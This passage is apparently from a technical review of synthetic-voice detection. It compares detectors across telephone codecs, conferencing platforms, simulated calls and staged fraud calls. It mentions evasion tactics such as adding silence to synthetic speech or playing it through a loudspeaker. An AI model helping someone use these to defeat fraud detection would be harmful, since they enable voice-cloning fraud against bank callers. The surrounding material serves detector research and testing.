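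That conclusion may well be right, but the tests differ in more than the channel. In the cable test, both the human and the synthetic speech come from ASVspoof 2015. In the recorded test, the synthetic speech also comes from ASVspoof 2015, but the human speech comes from NIST, the US standards institute. If the recorded training data had the same split, a detector could have learned to tell NIST recordings from ASVspoof recordings. Such a detector would have an EER close to 50% on the cable test, where all the speech comes from ASVspoof.

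The study also measured the effects of bandwidth and coding separately. A Gaussian mixture model with constant-Q cepstral coefficients had an EER of 2.24% on the original ASVspoof 2015 recordings, 45.46% at a sampling rate of 8 kHz, and 46.35% with the GSM codec added. Nearly all the increase came from losing the upper band, which fits the finding by Tak and colleagues that these features normally emphasise high frequencies.

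One detector, a convolutional network, did well on recorded calls, with EERs of 2.74% for text-to-speech and 3.00% for voice conversion on Smart Logger II, and about 1% for both on Smart Caller. Error rates also depended on language. With English-only training, the EER was 0.03% on English and 5.52% on Russian, and adding Russian training data cut the Russian figure to 0.51%. However, the human and synthetic speech in the language tests again came partly from different collections, so the lowest of these rates are somewhat suspect.

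### Seven channels in ASVspoof 2021

The organisers of ASVspoof 2021 avoided this problem by sending human and synthetic speech from the same database through the same channels. Their "logical access" test, the part of the challenge about telephony, has seven conditions:

| Condition | Codec | Sampling rate | Transmission | Bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | 16 kHz | None | 250 kbit/s |
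| C2 | G.711 A-law | 8 kHz | Internet call | 64 kbit/s |
| C3 | Unknown, then G.711 mu-law | 8 kHz | Public telephone network, then internet call | Unknown, then 64 kbit/s |
| C4 | G.722 | 16 kHz | Internet call | 64 kbit/s |
| C5 | G.711 mu-law | 8 kHz | Internet call | 64 kbit/s |
| C6 | GSM full rate | 8 kHz | Internet call | 13 kbit/s |
| C7 | Opus | 16 kHz | Internet call | 16 kbit/s, variable |

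The first paper on the challenge, by Yamagishi and colleagues, lists the sampling rates under the heading "audio bandwidth", which Liu and colleagues later changed to "sampling rate". C2, C3, C5 and C6 are ordinary narrowband calls with nothing above 4,000 Hz, so they cannot carry the 5,512.5 Hz tone from the worked example, though a reader who took the old heading literally would expect them to.

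Each condition has the same balance of speakers and synthesis methods, so differences between conditions come from coding and transmission. The evaluation set contains 14,816 human recordings and 133,360 synthetic ones from 13 methods. According to the overview in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), only four of the 13 generate their waveform with a neural vocoder, so the overall error rates mostly measure detection of speech made with other techniques.

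Participants could train only on clean speech from ASVspoof 2019, but the top five teams all altered it first, for example with codecs, noise or echoes. The winning team reached an EER of 1.32%, the runner-up 2.77%, and the best of the organisers' four detectors 9.26%. After the challenge, a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 front end reached 0.82%.

The organisers ranked the entries by a different measure, the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF). It assumes that a speaker verification system, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular customer, works alongside the detector. In the terms used so far, it is

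t-DCF = min over thresholds of (C₀ + C₁ × false alarm rate + C₂ × missed detection rate)

C₀ is the cost of the errors that speaker verification would make even with a perfect detector. C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the detector's errors, and C₂ rises with the share of fakes that speaker verification accepts. Like the EER, the measure assumes the best threshold for the test data.

Liu and colleagues found that the ten best entries had lower costs in the three 16 kHz conditions than in the four narrowband ones. The hardest narrowband conditions were GSM and the public telephone network. Costs were similar for internet calls over local and international links.

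Detection of some synthesis methods degrades much more than the average. For A18, a voice-conversion method that was already difficult to detect, the median cost rose from about 0.4 without coding to about 0.7 with GSM and over 0.8 on the public telephone network. A fraudster using such a method would be much harder to detect on a narrowband line.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that detectors were "robust to newly introduced encoding and transmission effects", with only a modest loss of reliability. The results support this conclusion for the contest itself, but the article also gives the best reason to doubt that the detectors were recognising synthesis.

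### How silence gives the answer away

In the ASVspoof recordings, human speech usually has longer silences before the first word and after the last than spoofed speech does. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to tell the two apart using only the length of each recording's opening silence in seconds. Its equal error rate (EER) on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set was 15.12%.

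The difference arises because people usually pause before speaking into a microphone, and the recording keeps that pause. Developers of text-to-speech systems often trim silences from their training data, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the generated speech starts immediately. Voice conversion begins with a human recording and mostly keeps its pauses. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of silent frames in each recording and found an average of about 0.4 for human speech, similar values for voice conversion, and clearly lower values for most text-to-speech.

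The content of the silence can also differ. Human pauses include breathing, lip movements and room noise, which a synthesiser may omit or reproduce badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of silence mattered most for detecting text-to-speech, and the content of the silence for detecting voice conversion. Liu and colleagues consider the content a potentially legitimate clue. The length of the silence is an artefact of how the database was built, and an attacker can change it with any audio editor.

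A telephone call barely changes the length of a pause. Suppose a recording opens with 0.6 seconds of silence, which is 9,600 samples at 16 kHz. Conversion to 8 kHz leaves 4,800 samples, which GSM packs into 30 frames of 20 milliseconds. The decoder produces 30 frames again, so the pause still lasts 0.6 seconds. AMR may replace the background sound with comfort noise, but the noise lasts just as long. The narrowband filter removes a vocoder's tone at 5,512.5 Hz but does not change the length of the pause.

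Müller and colleagues also submitted the single-number network's scores for the preliminary round of ASVspoof 2021, which covered conditions C1 to C4, and its EER was 19.93%. The network could not have recognised any artefacts, but it still performed far better than chance on data that included telephone and internet calls.

The organisers had prepared a test of this problem, which they did not disclose to participants. For this hidden track, they took recordings from all seven conditions and cut out everything that was not speech. The best entries had EERs below 10% on the main test and above 20% on the hidden track, and the loss was greatest for text-to-speech. With their own four detectors, they also tried removing only the pauses between words, or only the silence at the two ends:

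| Detector | All silences kept | No pauses between words | No silence at the ends | No silence at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM with constant-Q coefficients | 15.62% | 14.84% | 34.48% | 34.39% |
| GMM with LFCCs | 19.30% | 19.17% | 33.68% | 33.57% |
| LCNN with LFCCs | 9.26% | 8.82% | 34.02% | 35.10% |
| RawNet2 | 9.50% | 7.80% | 35.00% | 37.97% |

Removing the silence at the ends accounts for nearly all of the increase in EER. The abrupt joins that cutting leaves in the speech probably didn't confuse the detectors, since removing the pauses between words, which creates most of the joins, slightly lowered every EER. RawNet2 could in principle find subtle artefacts in the waveform, yet it ended up performing worse than the much simpler Gaussian mixture models.

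In all seven conditions, detectors had access to the same pauses, and no codec removed them, so a small loss from C1 to C6 may mean that the pauses survived rather than the artefacts. Detectors cannot have relied on the pauses alone, because detection got worse on narrowband lines, which suggests that they also used high frequencies. Measuring how well the remaining artefacts support detection after a call would require recordings without the silences.

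Classifiers built on newer networks still use silence as a shortcut. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of a frozen WavLM Base network. Trimming silence from the ends of the test recordings, but not the training recordings, raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. They used clean speech, so a phone channel did not contribute to the increase.

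### Detectors that do without the silences

Some detectors score almost equally with and without silences, which shows that the shortcut is avoidable. Wang and Yamagishi (2022), in *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, replaced the usual synthetic training speech with vocoded copies of the human recordings. A copy has the same pauses as its original, so their length carries no information about the class. In Wang and Yamagishi (2023), in *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure*, they extended the approach to larger front ends. Several of their detectors had these EERs on the logical access data:

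| Synthetic speech in training | Study | Main test | Hidden track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 fakes | 2022 | 7.53% | 28.80% |
| Copies, vocoders trained on other speech | 2022 | 17.98% | 19.49% |
| Copies, vocoders trained on the same speech | 2022 | 19.29% | 17.62% |
| ASVspoof 2019 fakes | 2023 | 2.69% | 15.56% |
| Copies, with two speech networks as front end | 2023 | 13.94% | 14.05% |

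The last row is the best evidence that detection on these channels need not depend on silence. The result is stable, but its EER of 14% is more than ten times the winning entry's 1.32%. The two rows from 2023 also had similar EERs on the hidden track, so most of the apparent advantage of training on ASVspoof fakes disappeared once the silences were removed.

Detectors can achieve lower EERs than these 14% to 20% after a phone call. Wang and Yamagishi's training copies came from only four vocoders, and most of the test fakes used other techniques. In the 2023 study, different training speech lowered one detector's hidden-track EER from 14.97% to 9.53%. The gain came from the GSM and public telephone network recordings, where the EER halved, perhaps because the new training speech had passed through similar codecs.

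In the 2022 study, Wang and Yamagishi also trained a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 front end on about 4,000 of WaveFake's English human clips and copies from four vocoders. Its EER was 41.57% on the transmitted ASVspoof speech and 44.48% on the clean 2019 test set. The telephone channel is unlikely to explain these errors, since the detector did no better on clean speech. Wang and Yamagishi suspect the single speaker in the training data and the mismatch between datasets. Near-perfect detection on simulated WaveFake calls therefore does not imply that a detector trained on WaveFake will work on other speech, even speech that was never transmitted.

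### Codec conditions in ASVspoof 5

For the next edition of the challenge, the organisers removed the silence at both ends of every evaluation recording. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes an evaluation set with an uncoded condition, C0, and 11 others. Conditions C1 to C7 keep a sampling rate of 16 kHz. For C8 to C11, the organisers lowered the rate to 8 kHz, applied a codec and converted the result back to 16 kHz. The narrowband codecs are Opus, AMR and Speex, an older codec for internet calls. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detector developer's paper, one further condition uses real telephone and Bluetooth devices. Most of the set therefore uses simulated channels.

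An early entry, described in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), had an EER of 1.17% on uncoded speech and 5.02% overall. It lost the most accuracy on narrowband Speex and on MP3 followed by the neural codec EnCodec. A later detector, described in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), varied much less. Its EERs were between 2.88% and 3.49% for C1 to C10, and its highest was 4.48%, for C11. That paper describes C11 as the most compressed condition, but the order of conditions in the Neural Defend paper suggests that C11 is the one with real devices, and so the only one not simulated in software.

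Neural Defend's own detector has much lower error rates, with EERs of 0.29% for narrowband Opus, 0.13% for narrowband AMR and 0.10% for narrowband Speex. The length of the silences at the ends of the recordings cannot explain these results, because those silences were removed. The results are good evidence that a strong detector can distinguish real from synthetic speech after narrowband coding, at least for the voices and synthesis methods in this benchmark.

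### Conferencing platforms in RTCFake

Conferencing software processes speech in other ways besides encoding it. Before encoding, a platform may suppress noise and cancel echoes. The receiving side may adjust the volume or generate missing high frequencies. The companies do not publish the details, so researchers can only send speech through the software and record the output.

In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent human and fake speech through calls on seven platforms: Zoom, QQ, WeChat, DingTalk, Lark, VooV and Telegram. They took the human speech, in English and Chinese, from public collections and generated the fakes with ten recent systems, seven for text-to-speech and three for voice conversion. One computer fed the recordings into a call through a virtual audio device, a program that takes the place of a microphone, and a second computer recorded what arrived. The dataset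 contains about 600 hours of speech from 307 speakers and pairs each transmitted recording with its original.

Xue and colleagues checked the pairs by running speech recognition on the transmitted audio and discarding recordings whose words no longer matched. This keeps the labels reliable, but it probably also removes recordings from some of the worst connections, where a detector would have the most trouble.

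Training used calls over Zoom and QQ. The development set, which determined when training stopped, added WeChat, and the evaluation set covers all seven platforms. It also includes four speech generators that were absent from training. The detector combined XLS-R with AASIST. Its EERs, in percent, depended on the training speech:

| Test speech | Trained on originals | Trained on transmitted speech | Trained on both | Phoneme-guided training |
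|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.42 | 9.57 | 6.09 | 4.84 |
| Zoom | 6.79 | 5.05 | 4.93 | 3.79 |
| QQ | 20.40 | 7.30 | 8.85 | 6.24 |
| WeChat | 13.10 | 8.05 | 8.10 | 7.03 |
| DingTalk | 12.56 | 8.79 | 8.53 | 6.76 |
| Lark | 16.72 | 10.53 | 10.97 | 8.51 |
| VooV | 16.07 | 11.77 | 11.65 | 10.17 |
| Telegram | 19.05 | 11.80 | 12.18 | 8.75 |
| All transmitted speech | 13.79 | 8.35 | 8.57 | 6.77 |

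Transmission raised the EER of the detector trained on original speech from 5.42% to 13.79%. The increase varied widely by platform. Zoom added little more than a percentage point, while QQ nearly quadrupled the EER, so a test on one conferencing service is weak evidence about another. Training on transmitted speech improved detection on every platform, including those absent from the training data, but worsened it on the original speech.

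Xue and colleagues' phoneme-guided training uses the pairs. A phoneme is a speech sound such as the *s* in "transfer", and it usually lasts for several frames. A recogniser marks where each phoneme begins and ends. The training program then averages the detector's internal features h_t over the frames of phoneme k:

p_k = (1 / |f_k|) × Σ h_t, summed over the frames t in f_k

where f_k is the set of frames and |f_k| their number. The program does this for the original and for the transmitted recording, and penalises the squared difference between the two averages. The full training loss is

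L = ½ (L_original + L_transmitted) + λ × D

where the first two terms measure classification errors on the two recordings, D is the difference between their phoneme averages, and λ sets its weight.

Averaging over each phoneme makes the comparison less strict than comparing frame by frame. Suppose a feature has the values 1, 5 and 3 in the three frames of a phoneme, and 4, 2 and 3 after transmission. The mean squared difference between frames is (9 + 9 + 0) / 3 = 6, but both averages are 3, so their difference is zero. The detector may therefore keep fine detail that varies from frame to frame. The phoneme version had an overall EER of 5.81%, compared with 6.55% for the frame version and 7.33% for simply training on both kinds of recording.

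Xue and colleagues motivate the method by showing that phoneme features changed less in transmission than frame features did. This is partly because an average of several values almost always varies less than the values themselves, so the lower error rates are better evidence for the method. Even so, an EER of 6.77% would mean about 677 false alarms per 10,000 genuine calls if the threshold were set where the two error rates are equal.

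The evaluation set also includes speech with echo and with office, café, rain, footstep and keyboard noise, none of which occurred in training. Noise suppression could hurt detection here, since a program that removes faint irregular sound may well remove faint artefacts too. The phoneme-guided detector had an EER of 3.88% on clean speech and between 9.30% and 13.40% with noise or echo. But these figures combine original and transmitted recordings, so separating the effect of noise from the effect of suppression would require a comparison with suppression switched on and off.

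Xue and colleagues also trained the same type of detector on eight public datasets. The version trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 51.15% on the original recordings, before any transmission. A closely related detector, also trained on ASVspoof 2019, reached 0.82% on the logical access test. Newer generators and different human speech had already reduced the detector to roughly chance level, so transmission could hardly make it worse. Its average EER on transmitted speech was 49.40%.

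This version improved to 29.70% on QQ, and five of the other seven also did better on QQ than on the originals. As with the WaveFake result, the channel cannot have added evidence of synthesis. Perhaps QQ changed human recordings with background noise more than it changed clean synthetic ones, or removed something that had misled the detectors.

### From prepared recordings to fraud calls

All these datasets consist of finished recordings and contain no live conversation. ASVspoof 2021, for example, uses English sentences that volunteers read aloud. On a real call, turns can be as short as a "yes", and the pauses depend on the other person and on the fraudster's tools. A fraudster who types each reply into a text-to-speech program will answer late, so the synthetic voice could have longer silences than a human one. A detector that had learned to associate a long opening silence with human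 speech would then mistake the fraudster's synthetic voice for a human.

These benchmarks also mostly leave out callers' devices. RTCFake bypasses the microphone, and the ASVspoof 2021 organisers fed existing files into their internet calls. Xue and colleagues list the variety of recording and playback hardware among the factors they did not capture. This omission affects genuine callers at least as much as fraudsters, because a bank's customers call from cars, kitchens and old handsets, and the false alarm rate depends on how the detector scores their speech.

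Another part of ASVspoof 2021, on compressed media files, shows how much the source of the human speech can matter. The winning entry had an EER of 0.33% when all the speech came from the ASVspoof 2019 database. Its EER rose to 23.39% when Liu and colleagues used human recordings from a 2018 voice-conversion contest and fakes from all sources. Silence may have contributed, since the proportion of silence in a recording alone could separate the two collections of human speech with an EER of 11.90%.

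Finally, a fraudster would choose fakes differently from a benchmark's organisers. A fraudster could try several voice generators and keep the one that works, or play the result through a loudspeaker, which Delgado and colleagues included in their call data. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding silence to the beginning and end of synthetic speech can fool detectors, and a fraudster could do this without knowing anything about vocoders.

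## Training experiments: what simulated channels teach a detector

Sending thousands of recordings over real calls is slow and costly, so researchers often train detectors on simulated calls. For training, a simulation only has to vary the properties that real lines also vary, so that the detector stops relying on them. A simulation that does this can still make a poor test, because the measured error rate will be wrong unless the simulation changes human and synthetic speech as a real line would.

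### Twelve devices and no codec

Very mild processing can make a detector trained on clean speech less accurate. *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems* trained three neural networks on ASVspoof 2019 speech, using LFCCs and their time derivatives, and then passed the test speech through the responses of 12 recording devices.

A device response is a list of weights h, and the software replaces each sample with a weighted sum of recent samples:

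y[n] = Σ_k h[k] × x[n − k]

This makes each frequency louder or quieter by a fixed factor. On a logarithmic scale, the factor becomes a constant that is the same in every frame, so it shifts the LFCCs but largely cancels out of their time derivatives. Unless the device almost silences some frequencies, the processed recording contains nearly all the evidence of the original. The networks' EERs rose steeply all the same:

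| Network | Original test speech | Average over 12 devices | Standard deviation over devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 3.25% | 27.75% | 7.44 points |
| ResNet | 5.23% | 48.78% | 18.80 points |
| ResNet-OC | 2.29% | 40.46% | 11.22 points |

The equaliser test by Wu and colleagues barely affected AASIST, which seems to conflict with this result. The two results may differ because AASIST works on the waveform, and because the equaliser changed each band by at most 12 decibels, while a cheap microphone may cut the ends of the spectrum by much more.

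The researchers then retrained ResNet-OC on the original speech plus copies processed with ten of the devices. Its average EER on those ten fell from 38.14% to 4.43%. On the two devices left out of training, the EER fell from 54.98% to 3.58% and from 49.17% to 4.41%. The processed recordings therefore still contained enough evidence for detection, and the clean-trained network had failed because they didn't match its training data.

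Retraining also helped on two other datasets, where the differences in recording conditions were real rather than simulated. The EER fell from 26.30% to 16.25% on ASVspoof 2015 and from 41.66% to 30.51% on speech from a 2020 voice-conversion contest. These error rates are still high, so device responses explain only part of the problem. Before retraining, synthetic speech had scored about the same across datasets, but human speech from the two new ones had scored as much more synthetic. If a bank used such a detector, its errors would mainly be false alarms on human callers, as with the low-rate neural codecs that Kim and colleagues tested.

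Another version used adversarial training, in which a small extra network learns to identify the device from the detector's internal features while training adjusts those features to make it fail. This lowered the EERs on the other two datasets to 14.38% and 27.07%, but did slightly worse than plain retraining on the devices left out of training. A version trained to *help* the extra network identify the device also beat plain retraining on the 2020 contest speech, with an EER of 28.85%, so it is doubtful that hiding the device from the detector caused the gain.

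### Simulated calls in training, transmitted calls in the test

The telephony task of ASVspoof 2021 was a natural trial for this approach, because participants had only clean speech for training and the organisers, Yamagishi and colleagues, had sent the test speech over real links. Cohen, Rimon and colleagues (2021), in *A Study On Data Augmentation In Voice Anti-Spoofing*, trained the same networks with and without simulated calls. Their simulator chose a landline, mobile, internet or satellite codec, changed the volume, limited the bandwidth, encoded the speech at a random bit rate and dropped random packets. The EERs on the transmitted speech were:

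| Network | Clean training | Training with simulated calls |
|---|---|---|
| OCS-ResNet | 21.41% | 6.59% |
| ResNet | 40.73% | 5.18% |
| SENet | 38.20% | 6.14% |

(The 6.59% seems to come from a run that also masked random parts of the spectrum. Two runs without masking reached 7.22% and 6.65%.)

These are large gains on real transmissions, but they are measured against clean-trained networks that were unusually fragile. The organisers' LCNN and RawNet2 detectors, also trained without simulated calls, had EERs of 9.26% and 9.50%. An EER of 5.18% is about 45% lower than those.

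Cohen and colleagues write that their detectors had trained on only two of the test's codecs, G.722 and GSM. However, their training list also includes G.711, which covers the test's A-law and mu-law codecs, so the only new ones were Opus and whatever the public telephone network used. Opus also contains a version of SILK, which was on the list. Combined, their detectors had an EER of 4.29% on Opus and 5.82% on the telephone network, no higher than the 5.82% on GSM, which they had trained on. They still did worse on narrowband lines than on wideband ones, as expected if the missing frequencies had held some evidence.

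Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *UR Channel-Robust Synthetic Speech Detection System for ASVspoof 2021*, combined seven networks trained on simulated calls, some also with device responses and adversarial training. The combined system had an overall EER of 5.46%. Across the seven conditions, its EER varied only from 4.47%, on a narrowband line, to 6.20%, while that of the organisers' RawNet2 varied from 5.84% to 16.72%. They did not report a version trained without simulated calls, so some of the advantage over RawNet2 may come from the networks themselves.

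Training distortions can help a detector without imitating a codec. *RawBoost* (Tak, Kamble and colleagues, 2021) distorted the training speech with steady noise, sudden errors in up to 10% of the samples, and random filters that also add harmonics. Training with the filters and sudden errors together lowered RawNet2's EER on the transmitted speech from 9.50% to 5.31%. Another team's RawNet2, trained with actual codecs, reached 6.36%. But a mixture of pitch changes, echo, noise and short gaps raised the EER to 15.66%, so the choice of distortions matters.

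### ADD-C: six codecs and lost packets

None of these experiments measures packet loss separately. Shi and colleagues measured it in software with ADD-C, a test set of 4,000 clips, with 500 human and 500 synthetic clips from each of four sources. One source is WaveFake with its original recordings. They call another ASVspoof 2021, but the counts they list for it, 12,483 human and 108,978 synthetic clips, match the untransmitted 2019 database. They processed every clip with each of six codecs at packet loss rates of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which gives another 120,000 clips.

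ADD-C uses the mobile codec AMR-WB and its successors EVS and IVAS, along with Opus, SILK and Speex for internet calls. Its clips have a 16 kHz sampling rate and it omits G.711 and GSM, so it represents modern mobile and internet calls better than classic telephony.

At 16 kHz, a 20-millisecond packet holds 320 samples. A loss rate of 20% removes about 40 of the 200 packets in a four-second clip, or 0.8 seconds of speech. A decoder usually conceals a gap by continuing the sound before it, for example by repeating the last pitch cycle more and more quietly. For a voice at 200 Hz, one cycle is 80 samples, so four repeats fill the gap. A sound that repeats every 80 samples can contain only multiples of 200 Hz, so a vocoder tone at 5,512.5 Hz would turn mainly into components at 5,400 and 5,600 Hz until the next packet arrived. Codecs that predict each frame from earlier ones may also need several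 frames to recover.

Shi and colleagues first trained three existing detectors (a Gaussian mixture model, LCNN and AASIST) on unprocessed speech. Coding without packet loss raised their equal error rates (EERs) by an average of 5.30 percentage points, and most results got worse as the loss rate increased.

For the augmented training set, they divided the remaining clips into six groups, ran each group through a different codec, and made a version at every loss rate. This gave 1,832,070 clips, none of them clean. They trained three new models on these clips, and the EERs hardly changed across the six conditions. The difference in EER between clean and coded speech was 0.003 points.

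A stable error rate can also be a high one, as a later experiment showed. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained 13 detectors on the augmented speech, including these three models. Here are the EERs for eight of them, in percent:

| Detector | Clean | Coded, no loss | 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
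| New attention network, MFCCs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| AASIST | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| RawNet2 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| LCNN | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
| ADD-C model, LFCCs | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.61 | 1.82 | 2.85 |
| ADD-C model, constant-Q coefficients | 33.35 | 33.58 | 33.47 | 33.44 | 33.64 |
| ADD-C model, waveform | 38.65 | 38.61 | 38.56 | 38.70 | 38.74 |
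| Gaussian mixture model, LFCCs | 46.87 | 47.51 | 47.37 | 47.10 | 46.68 |

Two of the ADD-C models were stable only because they performed poorly in every condition. The Gaussian mixture model with LFCCs was close to chance even on clean speech, although Frank and Schönherr's detectors of this type were nearly perfect on simulated calls. ADD-C has 36 synthesis methods and many speakers, which is probably too much variety for two Gaussian mixtures to model.

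The relative damage from coding and packet loss depended on the training. For detectors trained on clean speech, coding alone did considerable damage. For the five detectors in the table that worked after augmented training, coding added at most 0.24 points, and going from no loss to 20% loss added between 0.24 and 1.41 points. A codec changes similar sounds in similar ways, so a detector can learn to allow for it, but training cannot recover the audio in a lost packet. A 5% loss rate hardly mattered, presumably because the remaining packets still carried enough evidence.

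These low error rates are for codecs, loss rates and source datasets that were all in the training data. When Shi and colleagues left EVS and Speex out of training, the new network's EER on those codecs rose from about 0.6% to between 2.59% and 3.46%, depending on the input features. IVAS, an extension of EVS, stayed in the training data. When they left out all three codecs, along with loss rates of 10% and 20%, the EER was 2.37% with MFCCs, 4.18% with LFCCs and 10.34% with constant-Q coefficients. These tests still used the same simulator, which includes no echo, loudspeakers or mobile noise.

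### Why it works, and how it can backfire

Suppose a detector uses two measurements, A and B. A averages 0 in human speech and 4 in synthetic speech, and B averages 0 in human speech and 2 in synthetic speech. The two vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The best weight for each measurement is then the difference between its averages divided by its variance, so the score is 4A + 2B. Typical human speech scores 0 and typical synthetic speech scores 20, so the natural threshold is 10, halfway between them.

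Now let simulated calls shift A up or down at random, which raises its variance to 16. Its weight falls to 4/16, and the score becomes 0.25A + 2B. Typical scores are now 0 and 5, with a threshold of 2.5. On three real lines, a typical synthetic recording would get these scores:

| Effect of the real line | Clean training (threshold 10) | Simulated calls in training (threshold 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
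| No change | 20, detected | 5, detected |
| Lowers A by 6 | −4, missed | 3.5, detected |
| Lowers B by 3 | 14, detected | −1, missed |

The simulation only had to make A unreliable, not predict the shift of −6. This may be why the crude distortions in RawBoost worked about as well as codecs. Wang and colleagues similarly removed an unreliable measurement by hand when they discarded the high band. But if the real line changes B, which the simulation did not change, the augmented detector misses a fake that the clean-trained one would have caught.

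The same mechanism can also make a detector rely more on shortcuts. The codecs in these simulators don't change the length of pauses, so silence at the start of a recording is one of the most reliable signs of human speech during training. The results of Cohen, Chen, Tak and their colleagues all come from the main ASVspoof 2021 test, which kept the silences, so some of the improvement could come from greater reliance on silence. Tests on the hidden track would show how much.

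The labels matter too, since a detector that sees codec traces only in fakes will flag genuine callers. Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* that speech rebuilt by a neural codec could count as either bona fide or synthetic, and they extended ASVspoof 5 to compare the two choices.

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* reports mixed effects from training a detector to ignore codec traces. Training with seven neural codecs also improved an XLS-R detector on MP3, AAC and Opus at 12 kbit/s, none of which were used in training. Its EER on these codecs fell from 35.78% to 7.38% on the FoR dataset but stayed at about 25% on In-the-Wild. Training with the codec DAC alone made the FoR result slightly worse. The detector also became worse at recognising some speech from generators that end in a neural codec. Its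 EER rose from 21.81% to 31.28% on one collection of such speech, but fell from 29.39% to 23.09% on another.

### Measuring transfer to real calls

To find out whether simulated calls prepare a detector for real ones, researchers need to train it with and without them and test both versions on real calls. Adding a simulated test gives a two-by-two design. With invented EERs, it might look like this:

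| | Simulated test | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 30% | 25% |
| Simulated training | 2% | 15% |

The drop in equal error rate (EER) on real calls, from 25% to 15%, measures how well the training transfers to real calls. The drop from 30% to 2% on simulated calls shows only that the detector has learned the simulation, and it could have happened without any improvement on real calls. If both tests use the same human and synthetic recordings, the gap between 2% and 15% shows how much the simulated test overstates the detector's accuracy.

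None of the studies below reports all four results:

| Study | Clean training, simulated test | Simulated training, simulated test | Clean training, real test | Simulated training, real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveFake | Yes | No | No | No |
| Device responses (2021) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ADD-C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Phonespoof* | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues | Score plot only | No | Yes | Yes |
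| Chen and colleagues | No | Error curves only | No | Yes |
| RawBoost | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Cohen and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer from simulated to real channels, along with RawBoost; both used the ASVspoof 2021 recordings. *Phonespoof* suggests a large gap between simulated and real tests, but the two tests used human speech from different collections. It also has no detector trained on clean audio for comparison, so its high EER on recorded calls could still be an improvement over clean training. ADD-C covers many conditions but includes no real calls.

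Klein and colleagues found that training with simulated distortions (RawBoost and random rounding) could outperform training on real telephone speech, at least for identifying which system generated a fake, with a relative reduction in EER of 20.1%. This may be because random distortions cover more variation than a limited set of recorded calls.

The RTCFake dataset pairs every transmitted recording with its original, so it would allow a direct comparison of real and simulated transmission for training detectors. When Xue and colleagues trained on transmitted instead of original speech, the EER on real conferencing calls fell by 5.44 points. Training the same detector on simulated versions of the originals would show how much of that gain a simulation can provide. The result would apply to speech fed directly into a call, but speech played through a loudspeaker has further distortions that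 most of these simulators omit. Delgado and colleagues included loudspeaker speech in their training data.

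## Staged fraud calls and deployed detectors

The transmitted benchmarks use finished recordings sent down a line, whereas Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft had eighty participants phone call-centre agents, sometimes playing genuine customers and sometimes fraudsters with synthetic voices. Detectors trained mostly on public datasets did much worse on these calls than on the usual benchmarks, even though their training had included 8 kHz audio and simulated codecs.

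### The Fraud Academy calls

The participants had scripts but otherwise improvised. For the fraud calls they picked their own text-to-speech tools, ten in total, and either fed the speech directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. They called from different parts of the world on at least 16 types of phone, and used five types of loudspeaker.

The resulting dataset, Fraud Academy, contains 2,263 clips cut to 20 seconds of speech. Of these, 1,143 are human, 825 are fakes played through a loudspeaker and 295 are injected fakes. Delgado and colleagues kept all of them out of training and development.

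They made the calls for training by machine. First they cloned voices from two public speech collections with tools such as ElevenLabs, OpenAI's Voice Engine and YourTTS. Then they sent the clips into a staged call centre from two smartphones. For injection, the speech entered the phone over Bluetooth or through a cable to the microphone input. For playback, a studio monitor or a portable speaker played it in a room without acoustic treatment. The training data came in three sets:

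| Set | Contents | Synthetic clips | Human clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Training data from ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, plus the cloned clips as raw files | 198,839 | 24,366 |
| Presented | The cloned clips after injection or playback into a call, with some injected human speech | 63,895 | 5,965 |
| Augmented | Human speech, and copies of such speech from neural vocoders and codecs | 213,785 | 263,770 |

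The two public datasets supply 94% of the fakes in Base, so Base is close to what most researchers train on. Delgado and colleagues trained each of three detectors on Base alone, on Base with one of the other sets, and on all three sets together. Two detectors, WavLM-LLGF and WavLM-Nes2Net, use the large WavLM speech network, and the third is the small mel-spectrogram network.

### Results at a false alarm rate of 1%

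After training on all three sets, WavLM-LLGF detected 88.2% of the injected fakes and 76.3% of the played-back ones at a false alarm rate of 1%. The small network had the best result on injected fakes, 89.4%, but did worse on playback. These figures are averages over six decision points, after 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds of speech.

With Base training alone, all three detectors did much worse on the staged calls than in the laboratory tests. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without values. Its abstract says better training improved overall performance by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on the staged calls. The 39% matches the relative drop in the share of fakes that WavLM-LLGF missed in the pooled laboratory test, from 25.2% after Base training to 15.3% after training on everything. If the 57% is the same kind of drop, averaged over injection and playback, WavLM-LLGF missed roughly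 40% of the fakes in the staged calls after Base training.

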